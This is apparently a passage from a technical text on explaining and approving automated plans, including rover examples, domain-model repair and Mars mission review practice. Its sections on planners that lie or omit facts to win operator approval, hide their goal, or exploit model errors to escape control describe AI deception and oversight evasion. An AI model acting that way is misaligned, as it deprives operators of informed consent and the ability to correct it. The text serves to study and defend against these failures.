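Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that telling the truth takes less computation than lying, because there are far more false models than true corrections. If two models differ in four statements, a search limited to true corrections has at most 2⁴, or 16, models to consider. If the search also allows false models, it can include or omit any statement, so two models with 24 different statements in total give 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possibilities. This larger number offers little protection, because the search can stop at the first lie that works. The false claim about the road, for example, changes only two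 facts in the operator's model, one for each direction.

Lies of this kind can arise only if someone has deliberately programmed the search to allow them, and the operator may not be able to tell whether anyone has.

### Whether people accept such lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, surveyed people online about a search-and-rescue mission. Forty-nine imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. The scenarios included explaining a route with a false claim that a door was blocked, which was shorter than the true explanation.

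Respondents leaned towards approving this white lie, and about 60% of those who imagined lying to a robot approved. When told that the teammate would probably find out, they no longer leaned towards approval unless the teammate was a robot. They were more divided about steering a teammate away from an area by falsely reporting that it had already been searched. They were most comfortable with a summary of the map that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, and only 15% of those with a human teammate objected.

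The survey is weak evidence that people would accept false explanations of plans they have to approve. Respondents were told that the lie served its purpose more effectively, and the route in the white-lie scenario was a good one. No question covered a lie that hides a better plan, as in the rover example.

### The comparison with doctors

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare a robot that withholds the truth with a doctor who withholds bad news. In both cases, the better-informed party might improve the outcome by saying less. They quote an ancient text attributed to Hippocrates that advises doctors to conceal most things from patients. They also quote the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that patients had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's bag.

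But support for this practice has fallen among doctors and patients, and the comparison also raises several objections. One is that if a doctor hides part of the truth, it is unclear what the patient has consented to. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court found against a surgeon who hadn't mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove that they would have refused the operation. The same objection applies to plans, because approving a plan is a form of consent.

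Deception also erodes trust. A placebo depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, so it stops working if patients learn that doctors deceive them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this damage "cumulative harm", and an operator who works with the same planner for years could suffer it too. A liar must also predict the consequences of the lie, which is difficult for a machine in a changing environment. And doctors who conceal something are supposed to be helping patients regain their independence, an aim that most relationships between people and machines lack.

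In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either prevent AI systems from lying or obtain people's consent to it in advance. But an operator who had agreed to occasional lies could no longer treat a statement such as "The direct road is closed" as evidence about the road when deciding whether to approve a plan.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* proposes a test for lies in negotiations, based on whether there was an "invitation of trust". A negotiator's bluff might pass this test, but misleading someone who asks for an explanation before approving a plan probably wouldn't, since the explanation is meant to give them a reason to rely on the plan.

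### True explanations that leave out too much

By design, the shortest complete explanation includes only what makes the plan optimal in the listener's model and leaves any other mistaken beliefs uncorrected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, acknowledges that one could call this a lie by omission, but uses "lie" only for statements that the agent knows to be false. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* points out that leaving things out can also help the listener, because a full list of differences between the agent's and the listener's models can overload people and distract them from what matters.

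Let E be the explanation, M^H the listener's model and *d* a fact that E omits. The omission changes the decision if

decision(M^H + E) ≠ decision(M^H + E + *d*)

where decision(M) is what the listener would do if they believed M. Monotonic explanations, which stay complete whatever else the listener learns from the planner's model, prevent some of these omissions. But they guarantee only that the plan will still seem optimal, and people may care about more than cost.

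Suppose the ridge has no radio contact in the planner's model, but the operator believes the rover is always in contact. If radio contact doesn't affect the cost or validity of any plan, even a monotonic explanation can leave this fact out. An operator who wants to be able to stop the rover at any time might still refuse the ridge plan if they knew about the gap in contact.

Omissions can also make two explanations misleading together, even when each is enough for its own plan. Suppose the program explains the first rover's ridge plan by saying only that the direct road is closed. If it later explains a second rover's plan by saying that there is a tunnel, without mentioning the lamp rule, the ridge plan will look like a mistake.

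A program can also make its plan look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. When the direct road is closed, using the plain in both directions costs 4 more than using the ridge, but the mixed route costs only 2 more. An operator who hears only the first figure may overestimate how much the ridge plan saves.

A listener may not ask for an explanation if a plan matches their expectations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that the best plans for two different goals can be identical, so a plan can match even when the robot is pursuing a goal the listener doesn't expect. The listener might then approve the plan without discovering the robot's actual goal.

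### Errors in the wording

*Truthful AI* (2021) uses the term "negligent falsehood" for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A garbled explanation may fit the definition if the system could have checked it against a correct formal answer.

Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Hitori Puzzles*, used a language model to put a solver's proofs into words. In Hitori, players shade squares in a grid, usually of numbers. No number may appear twice unshaded in a row or column, and shaded squares may not share an edge. A square between two equal numbers must stay unshaded, because shading it would force both neighbours to stay unshaded. In one sample explanation, the language model wrote that shading the square "would allow" both to stay unshaded. The conclusion is correct but doesn't follow from that reason, because leaving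 the square unshaded doesn't prevent this either. In another sample, the model wrote that a square must remain unshaded, then treated it as shaded in the next line. The formal proof in the first sample was only one clause long, so even a simple proof can be explained incorrectly.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of project schedules and university degree plans. It warns that a language model used without a solver may wrongly describe a user's alternative as impossible. In the paper's method, a solver looks for a solution that includes the alternative and is as good as the recommended one. If there is none, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Templates put each constraint into words, a graph shows how the constraints are related, and the language model writes its explanation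 from this graph. With the graph, explanations included more of the relevant reasons and had fewer errors.

Even a correct solver result is easy to misstate. For the rover, "No plan with a cost of 9 or less uses the plain" could become "The rover can't use the plain". The second statement is false, and an operator who prefers the plain for safety would give up an available option because of it.

Explanations of goal conflicts carry a similar risk. The language model that writes the answers in Fouilhé and colleagues' chat system receives minimal conflicts and minimal corrections, each of which is a set of goals. For the rover with three jobs, {sample, beacon} is a correction, so dropping both jobs makes the task solvable. If the language model treated this set as a conflict, the operator would read that the rover can't do both jobs, when in fact it can.

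A program that translates the user's question can also introduce errors. The same chat system had a measured error rate of 9%, so a typical user, who asked about 11 questions, would have about one misinterpreted.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that language models write temporal-logic formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but no study in the survey reported an error rate for meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Suppose the operator requires the rover to stay off the ridge while carrying the sample, but the formula only prohibits it from ending there. A program that checks the ridge plan against this formula will find no violation, which gives the operator false assurance.

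### Three checks on an explanation

The first check compares the stated facts with the domain model:

1. Split the explanation into separate statements.
2. Match each statement to facts or rules in the domain model and problem description that the validator uses.
3. Reject statements that the model contradicts, and mark those it doesn't cover.
4. Add the remaining statements to the human's model and test whether they support the conclusion.

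For "The direct road is closed", the program must look for two open-road facts, one for each direction. Step 4 would also catch an explanation made of true facts that don't justify the plan. The matching in step 2 is the weak point, because a language model that misstated a fact might also misread its own sentence. Showing the operator the matched facts makes a misreading easier to notice.

The second check tests the user's alternative:

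1. Express the alternative as a constraint on the original model, without using the program that wrote the explanation.
2. Run a different planner on the result.
3. Validate any plan it finds against the original model.
4. Compare the cost with the claim in the explanation.

This check covers only alternatives that someone thinks of. Running the second planner once without any constraint is therefore worthwhile, because it could reveal a better plan that nobody asked about. A timeout still doesn't show that an alternative is impossible, and the two planners may have the same bugs if they share a component, such as a grounder.

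The third check tests whether the explanation survives further disclosure:

1. Add the explanation to the human's model.
2. List all remaining differences from the planner's model.
3. Test whether the plan stays optimal as the human learns these differences, in any combination.
4. Reject the explanation if any combination makes another plan look better.

The order of the first two steps matters. In the example of the false road closure, the models agree at first, so a list made beforehand would be empty. A list made afterwards contains the fact that the road is open, and disclosing it brings the cost of the best plan back to 7. But the list can be incomplete, because the program can only estimate what the human believes.

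*Truthful AI* describes a more informal version of this check, *truthfulness amplification*: asking follow-up questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. The operator might ask, "Does the model contain anything about the ridge that I haven't heard?" This could reveal the lack of radio contact, but only if the system answers truthfully.

The three checks have different blind spots:

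| Misleading explanation | Stated facts | User's alternative | Further disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The direct road is closed", although it is open in the model | Detected | Detected: a plan costs 7 | Detected |
| "Using the plain both ways costs 4 more", without the cheaper mixed route | Missed | Detected: the mixed route costs 2 more | Missed |
| No mention that the ridge has no radio contact | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the operator reads the full list |
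| "The rover can't use the plain", although it only costs more | May be missed: no single fact settles it | Detected | Missed |
| "The direct road is closed", which is false but matches the model | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### A domain model written to mislead

The last row is the most serious case because the explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose the supplier who wants measurements from the ridge also writes the problem description and omits the two facts that make the direct road open. A planner that works correctly will then choose the ridge plan, and a correct explanation program will report that the direct road is closed. The validator will accept the plan, and a certificate can prove that the plan is optimal for the model. A second planner will also treat the direct road as closed because it uses the same files.

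In this case, the deception happens before planning starts and doesn't require tampering with the search for explanations. Each later check then makes the result look more trustworthy. It would help to have someone other than the supplier write or review the model, and to compare the model with evidence the supplier doesn't control.

A dated photograph could expose the false closure, but other changes are harder to detect. If the supplier left the direct road open in the model but raised its cost from 3 to 5, the round trip would cost 11, and the ridge plan would still be the cheapest at 9. A photograph of an open road would agree with the model. Someone would have to measure the drive's actual cost to find the false figure.

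## Finding out whether the domain model is wrong

Suppose wind has covered the road from the ridge to the crater with soft sand since the last survey, and nobody has updated the rover's domain model. In the model, the ridge plan is still valid, optimal and well explained, but the rover gets stuck on its second drive.

### What a valid plan guarantees

A validator's verdict supports only a conditional guarantee. For a plan π and a model M:

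π is valid in M, and M is accurate about π ⇒ π reaches the goal in the world

"Accurate about π" means that the initial facts the plan relies on are true, its actions work and have the effects later steps need, and nothing else interferes. The condition covers only the plan's own steps, so a mistake about the plain can't make the ridge plan fail. Optimality requires more, because a mistake about any road could hide a better plan.

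Small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose each step has one effect that the plan needs, and each of these effects happens in reality with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A valid plan with 50 steps then succeeds with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60% of the time. The rover's five steps would succeed about 95% of the time. For a 50-step plan to do as well, each effect would need a probability of about 0.999.

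The steps are probably not independent, however, because many of them rely on the same rule. If the description of driving is wrong for sand, it is wrong on every sandy road. In the extreme case, all 50 steps depend on a single rule that has a 99% chance of being right. The plan then has a 99% chance of succeeding, but if the rule is wrong, other plans that depend on it fail too.

Errors can be more common in the plans a planner chooses than in the model as a whole. A planner that minimises cost may choose a route only because an error makes it look better than the alternatives. If the model wrongly listed the direct road as open, for example, the planner would send every rover that way.

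### Kinds of error and their symptoms

| Error | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Driving needs firm ground, but the model doesn't require it | An action fails although the model allows it |
| Missing effect | Taking a sample fills the only container, but the model doesn't record this | A later action fails; if the missing effect is a useful one, the planner may find no plan or add needless steps |
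| Wrong number | A drive costs 4 instead of 2 | The plan costs more than predicted, or the battery runs out |
| Absent event | Night falls and the solar panels stop working | Facts change although no action changed them |
| Wrong goal | The goal leaves out the return to base | The plan runs as predicted, but people don't want the result |

Some errors make a model too strict, and these are easy to overlook. If the model lists an open road as closed, the planner never uses that road, so no failed drive will reveal the mistake, and somebody has to notice instead that a good plan is missing.

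### Looking for errors before execution

The most direct method is to have experts read the model. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes MrSPOCK, a planner for the European spacecraft Mars Express. An expert could confirm some of its rules from memory, for example that maintenance takes 90 minutes and that the spacecraft needs four hours of uplink time in every 24. But Cesta and colleagues warn that even engineers struggle to check complex models by inspection.

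The domain description may also be incomplete by design. MrSPOCK's solver, not its domain description, contained the rule that maintenance windows must be two to five orbits apart, so a reviewer who read only the description would have missed it.

*Model checking* is an automatic search through the states that a model allows. Engineers used it on the domain models of NASA's Remote Agent, and it can also look for plans that shouldn't exist. For example, a modeller could give an ordinary planner the goal of having a rover at the base and in the crater at the same time. If the drive action didn't delete the rover's old position, the planner would find a plan with two drives, which would point to the missing effect. If no plan exists, an unsolvability certificate can prove it. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) detects and repairs flaws by making tasks unsolvable.

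This search finds only faults that somebody thought to describe. It wouldn't reveal the soft sand, because a model that omits sand contains no undesirable plans about sand.

Plans already known to work or fail in the world can be used to test the model, much as programmers test code. If a validator rejects a plan that works, that suggests the model is too strict, and if it accepts one that fails, that suggests the model is too permissive.

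Experts can use PPS to simulate a plan and compare the state after each step with what they expected. But a simulator that runs on the same domain model contains the same errors. A separate simulator can provide new evidence. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robotics, where a motion planner can test whether an arm can physically make a movement that the domain model allows.

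### Comparing execution with prediction

A domain model predicts the state after every action, so each step of a plan is also a test of the model. If *s* is the predicted state and *o* the observed one, the discrepancy is

(*o* ∖ *s*) ∪ (*s* ∖ *o*)

which contains every unexpected fact and every missing one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) separates anomalies, where the observed state differs from the predicted one, from cases where the rest of the plan is predicted to fail. If the rover finds its antenna folded when the model predicts that it is unfolded, the ridge plan can continue because no later step uses the antenna. The anomaly is still worth recording, since the next plan might need it.

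For the sandy road, the model predicts that the rover will be in the crater after the second drive, but the rover is stuck between the ridge and the crater. This shows that the second drive went wrong, but not whether the cause was the sand, a broken wheel or something else. If the rover can get free, driving it on firm ground would help to distinguish between the sand and a broken wheel.

Small differences between predicted and actual numbers can give a warning before an action fails. If a drive has a predicted cost of 2 but an actual cost of 2.6, the ground may be getting softer. A team that records only whether each action succeeded would miss this.

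### Repairing the model

Pascal Bercher, Sarath Sreedharan and Mauro Vallati surveyed model repair in 2025. According to *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), the survey distinguishes repairing a flawed model from learning one from scratch, and sorts repair methods by the condition the new model must meet. The new model may have to make an unsolvable task solvable, or accept or reject particular plans.

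*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) presents a method for repairing a domain model using only good plans, meaning plans that should work. The 2025 version by Lin, Grastien and colleagues also uses bad plans, each labelled with the first action that should fail. Each repair adds a fact to an action's preconditions or effects, or removes one. The program looks for the smallest set of repairs that makes every good plan work and every bad plan fail at the labelled action.

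Suppose the rover has completed the trip by the plain in both directions, so this is a good plan. The ridge plan is a bad plan that should fail at its second action. The domain model already contains facts of the form (firm ?a ?b), but only the action of towing a trailer requires them. New images show that every open road is firm except the one between ridge and crater. The repair could then proceed as follows:

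1. Without any repair, both plans work. The program lists the single changes that could help to make the ridge plan's second action fail.
2. It tries removing the effect that puts the rover at its destination. The ridge plan now fails at its second action, but so does the good plan. The program records that this change would require another one to compensate.
3. It tries making every drive require the sample. Both plans now fail at their first action.
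4. It tries making every drive require (firm ?from ?to). The ridge plan fails at its second action and the good plan works, so the program stops.

With the repaired model, the cheapest plan uses the plain in both directions and costs 13.

More than one repair would pass the tests. Requiring (firm ?to ?from), which reverses the direction of travel, would also pass, so a person would have to recognise which version makes sense. The team could also delete the facts that list the sandy road as open, but this would correct only one map, while the new precondition applies to every road.

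If the model had no facts about firmness, no change to the actions would work. The ridge and plain routes would differ only in name and cost, so any repair that blocked one would block the other. Lin and colleagues note that their algorithm never terminates when no repair exists. Someone would first have to realise that firmness matters and add it to the model.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even without variables, but the programs are often fast. The 2023 version took less than half a second on all but one of 5,460 test cases, each with one good plan. About 73% of its repairs undid an error the researchers had introduced.

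A model can pass every test and still contain many errors. In the 2025 experiments on 15 domains with random errors, repairs based on good and bad plans fixed about 44% of the errors on average, and repairs based on good plans alone fixed 26%. The method using both kinds of plan repaired all the errors in three domains where the errors were chosen to resemble problems in robotics, such as letting an arm pick up a block that has another block on top. The earlier method, using only good plans, found no repairs in two of these domains, because an overly permissive model still accepts every good plan.

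A finite set of test plans also can't express a general rule such as "never drive on ground that isn't firm". Sheng and Bercher's *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* therefore lets modellers state such rules in temporal logic, so that one formula can cover infinitely many plans.

Language models can use a clue that these programs ignore, which is the meaning of names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested this on 12 domains with random errors. They scored each set of repairs by F₁, which combines the share of proposed repairs that were correct with the share of errors that were repaired:

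| Method | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026), without seeing the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were better at guessing what the modeller had meant, but in one domain, based on a card game, both passed only 6% of the tests. They may also have seen the original domains during training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank plausible repairs while a symbolic program guarantees that the tests pass, but they have not yet built such a system.

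### Planning when the model may be incomplete

Sometimes a team knows which parts of the model are doubtful but has to act before it can settle them. Tuan Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati described a way to plan in this situation in 2017. As with a listener's uncertain beliefs, the modeller marks doubtful preconditions and effects as possible and gives each a probability. The robustness of a plan is then the total probability of the models in which it works:

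R(π) = Σ P(M), over all complete models M in which π is valid

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the road from ridge to crater is too soft and, independently, a 5% chance that the road from plain to crater is. Each road is either usable in both directions or in neither:

| Plan | Cost | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge both ways | 9 | 0.80 |
| Out by one route, back by the other | 11 | 0.76 |
| Plain both ways | 13 | 0.95 |

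The mixed plan is the least robust because it depends on both doubtful roads. If the team requires a robustness of at least 0.9, only the plain plan qualifies.

The rover may do better by gathering information on the way. Suppose it can see from the ridge whether the sand is soft. If the sand is firm, it continues at a total cost of 9. If the sand is soft, it returns to the base and takes the plain both ways, for a planned total of 17. The average planned cost is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 17 = 10.6, and the chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99. This strategy has a lower average planned cost and a higher chance of success than always using the plain.

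*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* applies a related idea to repair. When several repairs fit the evidence, the system keeps them all. The experiments measure the cost of its decisions rather than the accuracy of a single repaired model. For example, a team may not need to know exactly why the rover got stuck if the plain is the better choice under every plausible explanation.

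All these calculations cover only the doubts that somebody listed. If nobody has thought of soft sand, the ridge plan's calculated robustness is 1.

### When a language model writes the model

A language model can turn an ordinary description of a task into PDDL. A parser will catch syntax errors, but a well-formed file can still describe the wrong task. For example, if an operator writes "Fetch a sample and come back", the language model might leave the return out of the goal.

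*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that detects such errors. A language model receives a domain model and a description of a task, and writes the problem description. A program then compares this with a correct version. Because one task can have many correct problem descriptions, the program turns both versions into graphs of objects and facts. It adds the facts that must hold whenever the goal does, then tests whether renaming the objects can make the graphs match.

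Of the problem descriptions by GPT-4o (2024), 96.1% had correct syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. A version of Gemma 2 27B (2024) with extra training described the right task most often, at 34.2%. The language models often added object types that the domain didn't use, so some failures weren't misunderstandings of the request. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these types.

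The figures describe models from 2024, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* still relied on them in 2026 to argue that writing specifications is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on a different test. Its system writes both the domain model and the problem description, and can run VAL and a planner on these files and revise them. A second language model looks for steps that conflict with the original description, such as moving a ring from underneath another ring.

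Laule and colleagues ran the resulting plans in separate environments that contained the correct rules. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for the team's adaptations of earlier PDDL-writing methods and 74.5% for language models that wrote plans directly.

The 89.6% and the 24.8% aren't comparable, because PDDLCoder's test measures whether one plan works, not whether the PDDL is right. If a generated rover model left out the rule that tunnels require a lamp, every plan on a map without tunnels could still work. The first map with a tunnel would expose the error. An approver also lacks the test environment's correct rules, so a domain model written by a language model needs the same reviews and tests as one written by a person, including tests on situations the first plan doesn't reach.

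### World models as a basis for AI safety

A broader proposal for AI safety relies on the same conditional guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues call for AI systems with three components: a safety specification, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should also represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.

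Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about the world would be hard to obtain even if they did. Dickson therefore doubts that verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

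A simple bound shows the force of the objection:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is accurate) + P(the model is inaccurate)

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan's risk of failure is at most one in a million if the model is accurate, but there is a 5% chance that the model is inaccurate in a way that matters. The overall risk could then still be as high as about 5%. Better evidence about the model could change this bound far more than a better verifier would.

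Moving the problem can still be useful if it becomes easier to work on. People can read an explicit model, test it with known plans and compare its predictions with what happens. Threat modelling has the same difficulty, since a team can overlook a threat just as it can overlook soft sand. The proposal therefore seems most promising for systems with a narrow range of measurable effects, such as a rover on mapped ground.

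It is much less convincing for a claim such as "this AI system will never escape human control". A model supporting this claim would have to cover people, computer networks and the system's own abilities, and no one could safely test it by letting the system try to escape. A capable system searching for ways to achieve its goal might also find errors in the model, just as the rover's planner would choose a closed road that the model listed as open.

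## Reviewing and approving a plan before it runs

No check can guarantee that a domain model is accurate, so someone still has to decide whether a plan is good enough to run. This decision is unusually well documented in space missions. Mars is too far away for anyone to steer a rover in real time, so operators send each plan in advance and see the results later.

Approval can take months. Cesta and colleagues describe how the science and operations teams for the European spacecraft Mars Express refine a plan together, starting with three months of activities, working down to a single week, and then producing final instructions every two days. Rover teams have much less time, because each day's plan depends on where the rover stopped the day before.

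### MAPGEN and the approval meeting

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Their operators planned one Martian day, or *sol*, at a time with a program called MAPGEN. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, report that they had 19.5 hours for the whole process:

1. Scientists and engineers analysed the data from the previous sol.
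2. The scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, so that no time or energy would go to waste.
3. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner added the engineering tasks and used MAPGEN to build a detailed plan that obeyed the flight rules, which specify how to operate the rover safely.
4. The Tactical Activity Planner presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and sometimes asked for small changes.
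5. The team turned the approved plan into low-level commands, validated them and sent them to the rover.

The Tactical Activity Planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity. MAPGEN could build a whole plan automatically and fit in nearly as many observations as possible, but staff rarely used this option because they found the resulting plans hard to explain at the meeting. The plans also ignored preferences that the model couldn't express. For example, scientists could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing.

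Staff preferred to add a few observations at a time, which let them follow each change. They could also drag an activity to a new time. MAPGEN kept the activity within the range the constraints allowed and moved other activities as little as possible.

Suppose a rover starts a 30-minute sampling at 10:00 and takes a photo at 10:45. The photo must start 10 to 60 minutes after the sampling ends, and no later than 12:00, so the sampling can't start after 11:20. If the operator drags the sampling to 11:00, the photo has to start between 11:40 and 12:00, and the program moves it to 11:40.

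Bresina and colleagues write that their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner couldn't do something. MAPGEN could display a minimal set of constraints that contradicted each other, much like a minimal conflict between goals. Staff found this display useful when they edited constraints. But when they were building a plan, the set could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used the display. Some of these constraints came from the planner's decisions about the order of activities, which staff had never seen. Bresina and colleagues could typically make an explanation ten times shorter by merging related constraints, but a set of 300 would still leave about 30 items to read.

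### Remote Agent and a fault outside the plan

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Operators gave it goals, and it made and carried out its own plans on board. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) point out in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that nobody could intervene between planning and execution. People therefore had to approve the software and the planned scenarios in advance.

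*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team prepared for the experiment. They tested the planner on about 200 variations of the starting state and goals, and found and fixed over 800 bugs in Remote Agent in six months. Engineers who knew the spacecraft's subsystems read records of simulated runs, while a program checked the runs against the flight rules. Operators could also shut Remote Agent down with a single command.

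People raised objections that were outside the planner's scope. The original main scenario would have lasted six days, with a camera switched off three times and the engine running for about four days. In March 1999, mission staff worried about temperature effects and asked the team to leave the camera on. They also limited the engine to about 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid. The team replaced the scenario with a two-day one.

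When the experiment began, the planner searched for a plan differently than it had on the ground. The team later found that the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one used in the tests, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The plan was still correct, but nobody had meant to change the file.

The next morning, Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine. The fault was in the software that carried out the plan, where two parts were each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only with unlucky timing, and it had never happened on the ground despite thousands of opportunities. VAL could have correctly accepted this plan, and a more careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it either.

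The team quickly wrote a repair, but mission staff refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they approved a new six-hour scenario, which the team had designed and tested in about 10 hours. It ran on the unrepaired software because the fault was unlikely to recur and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did. The scenario completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

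### Perseverance and the activities that don't fit

The rover Perseverance landed in February 2021. According to The Planetary Society's *Preparing for five-hour operations*, its team aimed to finish a typical planning day in five hours. Planning one sol for the earlier rover Curiosity took 16 hours at first and 8 or 9 later.

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the tools meant to save this time. Science planners enter activities and constraints, and a program called Copilot chooses the start times. It also adds the periods when the rover must be awake and the heating its instruments need. The team then generates commands from the schedule.

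People still meet to discuss the plan. In an account published by NASA, Lydia Kivrak describes a kickoff meeting at the start of the day and a note-taker who records each decision and the reason for it for the next day's team. After locking the finished plan, the team goes over it once more at the last meeting. Kivrak says the note-taker's day ends about six hours after planning begins.

Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed, so an activity can fail to fit even when a different arrangement would have had room for it. The developers accepted this because the rover's own scheduler had to use the same method, since its share of the onboard computer is several thousand times slower than a typical laptop.

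*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a program that explains why an activity was left out of a schedule. Suppose the 40th activity in the priority order doesn't fit. Crosscheck tries to schedule it after only some of the earlier activities, halving the range each time until it finds the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. The activity placed just before that point conflicts directly with it, and changing anything placed later won't help.

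Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of constraints that clash. Suppose the activity could start at these times:

| Constraint | Possible start times |
|---|---|
| The scientists' time window | 9:00–11:00 |
| The arm is free | 9:00–10:00 and 12:00–13:00 |
| The radio link allows it | 10:30–13:00 |

Any two of these constraints can be satisfied at the same time, but no time satisfies all three. Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, so it would report these three together. The number of groups can grow exponentially, but in realistic plans the developers never needed a group larger than three. These explanations are much shorter than MAPGEN's, partly because Crosscheck considers a few types of constraint on one activity and treats the earlier activities as fixed.

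The science planner has to choose the remedy. In this example, extending the time window to 12:00 would work, and it is usually more practical than changing when a satellite passes overhead. If an activity fails for lack of energy, Crosscheck lists the earlier activities that used the most energy.

The developers held weekly test sessions before the landing. They report that planners could usually tell what to change from Crosscheck's notes alone, but that some terms would be unfamiliar without training. They did not measure how often the planners were right. Planners also have to remember that "failed to schedule" describes the result of one priority order and, unlike an unsolvability certificate, doesn't show that the activity is impossible.

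### Approving a plan that the rover can change

Operators traditionally sent a fixed timetable with generous margins. On Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, and the rover often sat idle. Since October 2023, a planner on board Perseverance has been able to adjust the timetable as conditions change. People now approve a set of activities with priorities, permitted times and dependencies, and the rover works out the details. According to Chien's 2026 talk *Trusted AI on Mars*, the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average.

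Nobody can read the final schedule in advance, so reviewers have to consider what the permitted changes could lead to. Suppose the rover must finish taking pictures before it drives, and must start driving by 14:00. It is expected to take pictures from 13:00 to 13:30. If this takes 40 minutes longer, the rover misses the drive. The operators can prevent this by telling the rover to stop taking pictures at 13:50, which leaves ten minutes to put the camera away. The earlier *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) recommends such cut-offs.

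*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how engineers tested the planner's first release against 154 requirements. They also ran it on plans adapted from the mission's earlier sols. The tests revealed 57 anomalies. The team addressed some by changing the software and others with measures such as a new flight rule. A flight rule may therefore exist because of a known weakness in the software, and a reviewer who waives it without knowing this could bring the fault back.

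Before the changeover, the rover made three short trials with the new planner, and over 150 staff completed a course with more than 10 hours of material. By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to the old method. This is a strong safety record, but it doesn't show how much is due to the planner and how much to the people who prepared its plans. Chien's figures don't include how many plans reviewers changed or refused.

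### Two drives planned by a language model

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, describes the process in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude analysed images from orbit and data on slopes, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose a series of waypoints. Before sending the commands, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software.

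Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. The rover's drivers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. If Anthropic is right, the drivers' review was valuable because they had evidence the planner lacked. Neither account shows whether the original route would have failed, and two drives are too few to estimate how often such a review matters.

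Claude wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, a formal language that the rover's operators already used, so the simulator could run them like any other commands. A program can check a plan written in a form it can interpret, even if a language model wrote the plan.

### What reviewers notice and what they miss

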